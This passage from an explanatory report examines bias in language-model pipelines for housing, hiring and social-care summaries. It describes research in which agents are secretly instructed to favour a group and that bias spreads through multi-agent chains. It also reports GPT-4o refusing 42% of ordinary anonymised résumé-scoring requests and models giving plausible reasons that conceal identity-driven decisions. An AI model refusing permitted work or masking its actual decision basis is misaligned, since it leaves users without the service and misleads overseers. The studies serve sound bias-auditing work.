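The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only two models were tested with both worked examples and DPO, and in those the worked examples did about as well as DPO or slightly better. DPO also reduced the bias present before retrieval more than it reduced the bias that retrieval added. In Qwen-7B-Instruct, stereotyped documents raised the bias score by 14.0 points before DPO and by 15.4 points after it. In the other two models, the increase was about two points smaller after DPO. DPO can also fail to help, or can harm, groups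 that are handled badly in its training data, as happened with transgender and non-binary people.

The neutral summary was the most consistent of the prompt methods. With it, average accuracy across four models rose from 56.1% to 68.3% on ambiguous questions and from 67.8% to 76.6% on clear ones. Worked examples brought smaller gains, to 61.5% and 69.2%. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for DPO. In these tests, however, the summariser only had to condense stereotypes that were irrelevant to the answer. If a housing file records that neighbours are threatening a family because of its race, a summary that leaves out race could remove the reason the case is urgent.

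### What a memory system keeps

Memory uses the same kind of search, but the collection grows as people use the system. The software saves details from a conversation, often as a short summary, and retrieves them when a later request seems related. A caseworker then doesn't have to explain the same things every day.

Stored memory can also turn one remark into a rule. Suppose a caseworker tells the assistant that an applicant from a hostel called Elm House missed two appointments, "like they all do there". The memory system saves this as "Elm House residents often miss appointments", leaving out who said it and on what evidence. When another resident applies a month later, the system retrieves the sentence and the model marks the case "standard". If the system saves that decision too, its memory holds two entries against Elm House residents. The second exists only because of the first, but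 they look like separate pieces of evidence. Fine-tuning a model once a year on its own past decisions creates a similar feedback loop, but memory can complete the loop within a day.

### A hundred conversations with a prejudiced user

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prejudice in memory affects later decisions. They ran six models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, through 100 simulated exchanges. The user asked ordinary exam questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced aside, such as one that blamed a group for a setback, expressed patronising concern or presented a stereotype as a statistic. The rewritten questions were still answerable, and the memory system saved each exchange.

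Every 20 exchanges, the researchers paused and gave the model decisions from a set of 3,776 scenarios, such as estimating the salaries of people with identical qualifications. The model could use its memory during these tests, but the tests themselves were not saved. Its decisions were scores from 0 to 100. For each of nine characteristics, including race, gender and disability, Ma and colleagues calculated the spread between groups:

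spread = square root of the average of (group's average score − average across groups)²

Two groups that average 55 and 45 have a spread of 5.

With asides in 30% of the questions, the average spread grew by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges in DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0. With that increase, two groups that started out equal would end about 11 points apart. The increase in the same model was much smaller with LangMem (2.31 points) and Letta (1.72). In Claude Haiku 3, an older model, the increase was 0.72 points with Mem0, 2.43 with LangMem and 0.23 with Letta. The spread changed relatively little in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

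The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was also resistant. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models are less sensitive to context and so are influenced less by their stored memories. This is hard to reconcile with *The Other Side of the Coin*, in which retrieved text affected the smallest Llama model most. The tasks were very different, so neither study supports a general rule that small or large models are safer.

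Prejudiced asides about a single characteristic also increased the spread for other characteristics in 70% of comparisons, but asides about age often reduced it. The asides about age tended to stress speed and efficiency, which may have drawn the model's attention away from religion or nationality.

The experiment tested prejudice that came from users, not the loop in the Elm House example, where the model's own decisions become evidence for the next ones. The spread also shows only that groups scored differently, so a model that began to favour a marginalised group would get the same result as one that began to penalise it.

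### Labelling suspicious memories

A standing instruction to stay neutral helped only a little. With LangMem, it reduced the growth in spread from 2.31 to 2.21 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2.43 to 2.06 in Claude Haiku 3. Ma and colleagues found that the instruction sometimes made a model overcompensate for marginalised groups, which also increases the spread.

The other remedy uses a second model without memory to check the stored exchanges for bias. It labels suspicious ones with the type of bias and whom it favours, and the main model then sees the label with the memory. The idea is that models already avoid bias they recognise, so labelling hidden bias should help them avoid that too.

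With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, growth in that model's spread fell from 5.65 to 2.55 with Mem0, from 2.31 to 1.05 with LangMem and from 1.72 to 0.98 with Letta. Claude Haiku 3 had proportionally similar reductions. With the small Llama model as the checker, growth with Mem0 rose to 6.25. So the remedy depends on a checker that can spot subtle prejudice, and even DeepSeek-V3.1 left about half of the growth.

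Labelling the prejudiced sentence also leaves it in memory. The housing office could save only facts with a source and a date, such as "missed appointments on 3 and 10 March". It could also keep the model's past recommendations out of memory, so that the model never retrieves them as evidence.

### Profiles that should make no difference

Stored memories can affect an answer even when they contain nothing prejudiced. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. One question asked what a man named Kevin most likely feels after an unexpected promotion. Some prompts included a profile of the user, who was not Kevin. The profile described either an advantaged person with money and useful connections or a disadvantaged person facing social and economic barriers. In the study's illustration, the answer changed from "joy" with no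 profile to "pride" for an advantaged user and "relief" for a disadvantaged one.

Human reviewers had removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background, which left 33. The table gives accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
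| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, did significantly better for disadvantaged users. In Claude and Llama, most of the lost accuracy came from having any profile. Either profile lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, while the gap between the two kinds of user was under 3 points. With those models, leaving out an irrelevant profile would improve accuracy for both kinds of user.

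Fang and colleagues also tested DPO on two small models, using 500 examples that rewarded correct answers unaffected by the profile. In Gemma 2 2B, advantaged users went from a 5.5-point lead to a 2.3-point deficit. Accuracy on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, but the score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 59.5% to 55.4%. In Qwen3 1.7B, the lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4, and the instruction-following score fell from 60.9% to 58.8%.

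The profiles in the main experiments were fixed text at the start of the prompt, so the experiments show how a stored profile can affect a model's answers but not how bias builds up. An emotion test also differs greatly from a housing decision. Even so, an assistant that remembers an applicant's history might read the same sentence as distress from one person and a routine complaint from another. The office can check for this by giving the assistant the same note with and without the stored profile.

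### When one model's judgement becomes another's input

Some organisations divide a task among several agents, meaning language models with separate roles that pass their outputs to one another. One might summarise the housing note, another assign a priority and a third review the result. The summary then acts much like a retrieved document. If it calls an applicant "uncooperative", the next model may never receive the sentence in the note that explains why.

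Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted bias in agents to see how far it would spread. The agents predicted which of 395 students would fail a maths course. In the runs described here, the researchers secretly told some agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured the resulting shift by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for female students to the rise for male students. If the female rate fell by 10 percentage points and the male rate rose by 5, the shift would be 15 points.

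In the simplest chain, one agent described patterns in the data and a second made the predictions. When only the first had the biased instruction, the predictions shifted by 22.8 points in Gemini 3, 14.5 in Qwen3.6+ and 6.6 in GPT-5.4. The shift was close to zero or slightly negative in the other two models. A biased description can therefore sometimes influence a model that has no biased instruction.

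A longer chain added a statistical predictor and a third agent as a judge. The system used the predictor's result if the prediction agent agreed with it, and otherwise the judge decided. The table compares the sum of the three agents' separate effects with the effect when all three had the biased instruction.

| Model | Separate effects added together | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 points | 36.6 points |
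| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 points | 9.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8 points | 8.3 points |

The combined bias was greater than the sum of its parts, as Wu and colleagues describe it, in only two of the five models, and GPT-5.4's excess was small compared with the uncertainty in its results. Gemini 3's result still points to a real weakness. When only its prediction agent was biased, adding the predictor and an unbiased judge cut the shift from 47.6 points to 7.7. Much of that protection disappeared once the judge had the same bias.

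A housing office could create this weakness by accident if it used one model to summarise, score and review, because any bias in that model would be present at all three steps. An ordinary bias may be weaker than an explicit instruction to favour one group, so the office would have to measure it. It could run its paired notes through all three steps, save each output, and then repeat the run with summaries written by a person. If the gap in priorities shrinks, the automatic summaries were contributing to it.

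## Hiring with the employer's own context in the prompt

The simplest way to adapt a model is to paste the organisation's text into its instructions. An employer that screens applications with a general model might add the company's name, a page about its culture and a sentence on how few people it can interview. The model's weights and the résumés stay the same, so a gap between groups of applicants that appears after this step comes from the added text.

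### A simple prompt and a realistic one

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared simple and realistic hiring prompts using up to 120 real résumés from IT workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him). Seven models decided whether to interview each candidate. The simple prompt contained little beyond the task and the résumé. The realistic prompt named Meta as the employer, described the openings as mid-level IT roles, and included a long extract from Meta's careers page. Other versions replaced Meta with General Motors or Palantir, and some added a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

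Every prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another told it neither to favour historically disadvantaged groups nor to discriminate against them. The table shows percentage-point gaps in interview rates, which were calculated from the published rates and averaged over the four instructions. A plus sign means that Black candidates, or women, got more interviews.

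| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta's text | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.3 | +6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.1 | +8.9 | +1.1 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | +8.4 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +1.1 | +6.6 | +3.8 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

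With the simple prompt, no race gap exceeded 2 points. With Meta's text, all seven models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, although Gemma-2's gender gap was negligible. In Mistral, the employer's text widened the race gap by 9.7 points. When instructed not to favour either side, Gemini still favoured Black candidates by 10.8 points.

The anti-bias instructions may have done less to keep the gaps small in the simple test than it seems. GPT-4o still favoured women by 3.8 points in that test. All the published rates come from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been without one.

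The simple test also limited how large the gap could be, because the models accepted nearly everyone. Mistral interviewed 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's text. As in the hospital example, a slight preference changes more decisions when more candidates are near the cut-off. But if candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the lower interview rate alone would have raised Mistral's gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5, so most of the increase to 11.6 must have another cause.

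### Reasons that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks also had models write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding. With Meta's text, this nearly eliminated Gemini's race gap (0.2 points), but adding the top-10% rule raised it to 7.2. The rule also raised the gap from 2.7 to 7.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test, but only from 3.8 to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Under a strict rule, a few points can be a large relative difference. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o interviewed 12.6% of Black candidates, twice the rate for white candidates (6.3%).

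Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for references to race or gender and found none, even in 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. One résumé described an IT specialist with a military background. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview and wrote that the skills were transferable. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it rejected him and wrote that the same background might not put him in the top tier. Each explanation sounds sensible alone, so a manager who read only one would have no reason to object.

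### When the gap runs against white and male candidates

White people and men have historically had the advantage in American hiring, but giving them fewer interviews, as the models did here, is still unequal treatment. Todd Baker lost an interview because of a name and a pronoun, which have nothing to do with the job. An employer may decide to try to correct under-representation, but then someone chooses the policy and is accountable for it. These models were told not to consider race or gender, and the size of the gap varied with prompt details that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

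Black applicants could still do worse overall, even with a gap in favour of Black-associated names. Törnberg's results on dialect suggest that an applicant could lose much more from the way they write than the little they gain from their name.

The direction of the gap complicates the claim that models simply copy historical prejudice, which should lead them to favour white men. One older model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, does favour them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American job postings, where each pair differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 offered phone interviews to applicants with white-associated names 2.1 percentage points more often, and it favoured men by 1.9 points. The racial gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large companies.

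None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-associated names. Seven clearly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.0 points, and the other six showed weak or no evidence of a gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The prompts named the employer but included no text about its culture and no selection rule, which may be why the race gaps were smaller than with Meta's text.

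GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race or gender gap, but changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, or 7.4%. It favored the Black-associated name in 904 of these pairs and the white-associated name in 871. Some of the changes may be random, but they show that equal interview rates for two groups don't guarantee that a name won't affect the decision about an individual.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in web text and later became more precise. They compared finished products, so this remains a hypothesis. The closest before-and-after evidence comes from Gadhia and colleagues, who found a shift towards women in OLMo's stories, but they weren't testing interview decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap instead. When they removed that language from the prompt, the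 three commercial models still favoured Black and female candidates by similar amounts.

The wording of an employer's job advert can also disadvantage women. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acting as recruiters scored women about 0.8 points lower on a ten-point scale when an advert used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and dominance, than when it used "communal" language about cooperation. Men's scores did not change significantly.

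### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender that the models were using. Their method edits the model's activations. Each layer's list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and race or gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. The repair has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
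2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction that separates the groups. Rescale it so that numbers which naturally vary a lot don't dominate.
3. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint as the neutral value.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the neutral value along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

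The same steps give a direction for gender. For one direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction, scaled to length one, v · u is the position of v along u, and b is the neutral value. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, the first tracking race and the second experience. One version of a résumé gives (5, 7) and the other gives (1, 7). With a neutral value of 3, both become (3, 7), so later layers receive the same value for experience and no difference in race. Real activations are less neatly separated, and a direction for race may also carry other information.

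The edit applies at every layer and to every word. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint, but the Gemma-3 models then could not give valid answers. They tested the final method on the four open models. The table shows results with Meta's text before and after the edit, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | Share interviewed | MMLU |
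|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 → −0.6 | +6.8 → +2.4 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 → +0.2 | +2.6 → +0.7 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 → +0.5 | +2.0 → +1.1 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 → −0.5 | +0.3 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |

The race gaps almost disappeared, and the largest remaining gender gap was 2.4 points. But these are averages over four instructions, so opposite gaps can cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another.

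Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the share of candidates interviewed mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit also changed how strict the models were. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B interviewed 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Treating them equally could have put both groups somewhere between those figures, but the edited model interviewed 67%. Mistral's rate fell below its earlier rates for both groups. Nobody knows whether the edited models chose better candidates, because the résumés had no correct answers about whom to interview.

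The method requires access to the model's internals. An employer could use it on an open model it runs itself, but only the developers of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini could apply it to those models. The directions also cover only race (Black and white) and gender (men and women). Someone would have to find and test new directions for other groups.

### Removing names in Japan

Employers without that access can remove names before the model reads an application. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

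All five models scored women higher than men, by 0.16 points on average, although the difference was not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, which is surprising in a country where they hold only about 11% of management positions. The average difference is small, but it could decide who gets an interview when candidates are nearly tied.

Telling the models to disregard names and gender reduced the difference only to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. Replacing the names with a neutral placeholder removed nearly all of the difference. This was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and became identical without it. The experiment confirms that the models were responding to names, but it can't show how well name removal works on real applications, which contain other cues. GPT-4o refused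 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the results for name removal cover only the other four models.

### Cues that remain without a name

A candidate's college can reveal race as clearly as a name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from one with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text in the prompt, the four open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points. The internal edit cut these gaps to about 2 points or less, even though its directions came from other material. This suggests the models were responding partly to race, not only to the colleges' reputations.

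Languages, hobbies and volunteering can have the same effect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, adding details that suggested ethnicity and gender. A model could identify ethnicity from languages alone, while hobbies and activities mostly revealed gender. Across 18 models, the best-placed group's chance of getting the top score for a job was on average 6.3 percentage points higher than the worst-placed group's. Asking for reasons raised the average to 7.2, though the gap shrank for some models. Résumés with cues for Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those for Malay and Indian women were near the bottom. Chinese people are the majority in Singapore, so here the gap did favor a group that already had an advantage.

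Some of those details could be relevant to a job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and a housing office with Tamil-speaking applicants has good reason to value a caseworker who speaks Tamil. But in a smaller test that changed only the stated languages, for jobs that required none of them, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found much less effect on decisions. The study kept the languages identical in 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background in 76% of cases overall, and in every case when the cues were explicit. Yet average suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. So a model can identify someone's background without noticeably changing its assessment. However,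 most of these models shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting test could hardly have found a gap.

A career gap is another cue, since it may reflect childcare, illness or a prison sentence. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models agreed when asked directly that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others. As with dialect, a model's answers may not match its decisions. To check for this, an employer would need to submit the same résumé with and without a gap, keeping the total years of experience equal.

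Wording can also signal gender, even when the applicant didn't choose it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from the same job profiles under male and female names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier could still reliably tell which résumés had been written under a female name, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. Whether the name was Turkish or German left much weaker traces. If an applicant uses a chatbot to write a résumé, deleting the name afterwards may not hide their gender.

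### More interviews, lower pay

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models from 2023 and 2024 were more likely to hire women than men and rated women's qualifications higher, but most of the models offered women less money.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested pay in more detail. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The estimates for men were higher in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

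The versions also differed in wording, reflecting how people often describe men and women. The male version might use "technical lead" and the female one "people manager". In a follow-up test with 300 résumés and four models, male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the pay gap. The part due to wording would have remained even if the name had been removed, but it is harder to judge because a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs.

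### Testing the prompt that will be used

An employer can't rely on a test of the model alone, because the text it adds to the prompt may create a gap between groups of applicants. If the housing office uses a model to screen applicants for a caseworker's job, it should run paired résumés through the exact prompt it plans to use, including the advert and the number of interview places. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changes any of that text. It should also test résumés without names, varying schools, languages, career gaps and wording one at a time.

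The format of the test also affects how much bias it appears to show. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two equally qualified candidates, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias vanished. An employer that scores applicants separately should therefore test the model's separate scores. If it has to rank applicants, it should show the model each pair in both orders.

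Equal treatment also does little good if the model can't recognise a good application. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, and many other models did worse. The housing office could add such pairs to its test and check whether the model overlooks the better candidate more often when they belong to a particular group.

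## Care notes and homelessness services

When a model only summarises a social worker's notes, any bias in the summaries takes effect through the decisions of the people who read them. The model makes no decisions itself, so an auditor can't compare its decisions across groups, as they could by counting the interviews a hiring model offers to each group.

Several English councils already use language models in this way. Magic Notes, a tool made by the company Beam, transcribes a conversation with someone who needs care and drafts a summary. In Newcastle, an OpenAI language model writes the summaries, according to the city council's public record of the tool, *Magic Notes*. Bath and North East Somerset Council uses Magic Notes in adult and children's social care. It also uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise information, and an officer checks everything Copilot produces. The Local Government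 Association's *Kingston Council* describes how Kingston adopted Beam's software to speed up writing case notes and assessments.

Most of what is known about these tools concerns time and accuracy. In research that Beam commissioned, care staff said Magic Notes saved time but that they had to correct errors and assumptions in its summaries (Community Care, *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils and found that evaluations of the tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*).

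Use of AI in social care is likely to grow. Eichler reported in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (2026) that the council hopes an AI tool can help replace more than 20 jobs it is cutting. If a council loses staff who know its residents, fewer people will notice when a summary leaves something out. Three days later, the Department for Education published non-statutory guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The government also funds work to identify emerging risks in adult social care, which Lacey describes in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (2026).

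### The same note about a man and a woman

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. It used social workers' notes describing people's needs at the time of an assessment, taken from a London council's records of older people receiving care between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each note and then wrote a second version with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman removed notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs.

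Four models summarised both versions of every note at six length limits. Two were small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two were from 2019, BART and T5. Rickman compared the summaries in three ways: how positive their tone was, as scored by automatic classifiers, how often they used terms from four themes, and which individual words they used. The table gives the number of terms from each theme in the two newer models' summaries.

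| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. The paired notes contained these terms equally often, so Gemma introduced the entire gap. The experiment can't show which stage of Gemma's training caused it.

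Gemma's summaries also sounded slightly more positive for women, but a more positive summary in a care record may just mention fewer problems. The two classifiers barely agreed (a correlation of 0.09), so the counts of themes and words are better evidence.

The differences in wording were larger. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite" appeared more often for women, usually to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. In one pair, the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

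Gemma also began many of the women's summaries by describing the note instead of the person, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs." The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. In a summary with a strict length limit, this kind of opening leaves less room for diagnoses, which may explain some of the missing health terms. Invented illnesses do not explain the gap, because Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a term that was not in the note.

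Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures. But Llama 3 had also written the swapped notes, and Rickman discarded pairs in which the swap changed too much. This could have removed some of the notes that Llama 3 handled differently for men and women. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia content. Still, Gemma was given the same 617 pairs, so a council's choice of model can affect how its records describe women.

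### How a softer summary could reduce someone's care

One of Gemma's pairs describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. The man's summary mentions a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The woman's summary describes her as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations".

Suppose a manager has one assessment visit left this week and reads only these summaries. The man would probably get the visit. If the woman waits another month for hers, she goes without help until then, even if the social worker sees at once how much she needs. The social worker may also arrive expecting someone who copes well. The summary stays in her file, where next year's reviewer may read it instead of the original note.

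Rickman did not observe any care decisions, so this chain of events remains a hypothesis. Nobody has measured how many hours of care a person loses when a diagnosis is left out, and an in-person assessment might correct most of the difference. Emphasising need can also have drawbacks. A blunt summary might lead a council to suggest a care home to a man who could stay in his own home.

The results also don't show how Magic Notes describes men and women. Rickman tested small models on short written notes, whereas Newcastle's tool uses an OpenAI model to summarise conversations. Rickman published the code, so a council could run the same comparison on its own tool and extend it to ethnicity and disability. The council should also read some of the paired summaries. In one pair, BART added a sentence to the woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs",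 but not to the man's. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference is too small to be statistically significant, but a single such sentence could change how a social worker treats someone.

### Ranking households in St. Louis

A model that ranks applicants comes closer to making the decision than one that writes summaries. *Street-Level AI* tested whether language models could rank households that had sought homelessness help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The records contained each household's answers to the VI-SPDAT questionnaire and its official score. To keep the records private, the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B.

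A model can't reliably put hundreds of households in order in one step, so the researchers built each ranking from comparisons:

1. Choose about 40% of all possible pairs of households at random.
2. Show the model both households' answers and ask which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme. The other gets emergency shelter.
3. Combine the choices into one ranking, in which a household rises by winning comparisons, especially against others that also win often.

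They ran the whole procedure twice with each model. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The last two columns give a figure for each run.

| Households | Llama, first run and second | DeepSeek, first run and second | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
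| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.20 is very low for this purpose. Suppose 100 households compete for ten places and their scores follow a bell curve. Only about two of the top ten households on the first list would also be in the top ten on the second, compared with one by chance. Even at 0.48, the highest correlation in the table, only about three would be in the top ten on both.

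The models did not seem to assess need consistently. Living in a car was among the five answers that most influenced Llama's rankings of single adults in both runs, but it pushed households in opposite directions. Unanswered questions also affected several rankings, which is worrying because someone may decline to answer a question about self-harm or abuse for reasons unrelated to how badly they need housing. The order in which households were presented may also have contributed. In Chen and Xiao's hiring test, models choosing between two candidates mostly picked the one presented first, and a model that did the same here would rank households almost randomly.

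A second experiment compared eight mostly larger models on ten fixed pairs of households. Each model usually made the same choice when given the same pair again, so the instability in the rankings may not apply to larger models. But different models chose different households. When the models were given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always gave transitional housing to the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Either policy is defensible, since the first helps the households in most danger and the second helps those most likely to succeed. An agency that lets the model decide would adopt one of these policies without debating it, and might switch to the other when it changed supplier.

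These experiments measured consistency and did not compare racial groups, or disabled people with non-disabled people. A random ranking might treat every group equally on average but still allocate homes by chance.

### When the official score is contested

The models' rankings had almost no relationship with the VI-SPDAT, or with a second St. Louis score based on medical frailty. Part of the reason is that the prompt described providers as deciding by need and available resources, but did not include either score's rules. Adding those rules might have brought the rankings closer to the scores, though an agency that only wants the VI-SPDAT score can add up the points without a language model.

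It is also unclear whether the models should match the VI-SPDAT score. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* describes evidence from Los Angeles that white clients tended to score higher than other clients, and that the score did not accurately capture vulnerability. Los Angeles now uses the score to decide who is eligible for housing, but not the order in which people receive it. A model that reproduced the score perfectly would also reproduce its racial bias. *Street-Level AI* acknowledges such problems but argues that the scores at least came out of a political process through which a community decided how to share scarce help.

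The researchers also tested the rankings against caseworkers' decisions by checking how often a household that received intensive housing ranked above one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 69%, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, no ranking scored above 57%. The researchers concluded that the models predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores did, but only 68 single adults had received intensive housing, and the margins of error for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap. Caseworkers' decisions also depended on which homes were vacant that week, so they are a poor record of who needed housing most.

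A third option is to judge a ranking by what happens to people afterwards. The Los Angeles study showed 13 policymakers two versions of a matching tool that does not use a language model. One gave every racial group the same chance of getting permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with support services. The other gave every group the same chance of leaving homelessness successfully. The policymakers disagreed about which was fairer. One feared that the second version would learn from a past in which some groups rarely received help, while another objected to the first because not everyone needs that kind of housing. Black clients in Los Angeles get permanent supportive housing at least as often as others but return to homelessness much more often, so the same system can look fair by one measure and unfair by the other.

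The housing office could first check whether its model ranks the same households in the same order twice, and then ask whether that order is fair. The first check doesn't require settling this dispute, because two very different rankings can't both be a sound basis for deciding who gets a home, whichever standard the agency adopts.

### Homelessness policy in four places

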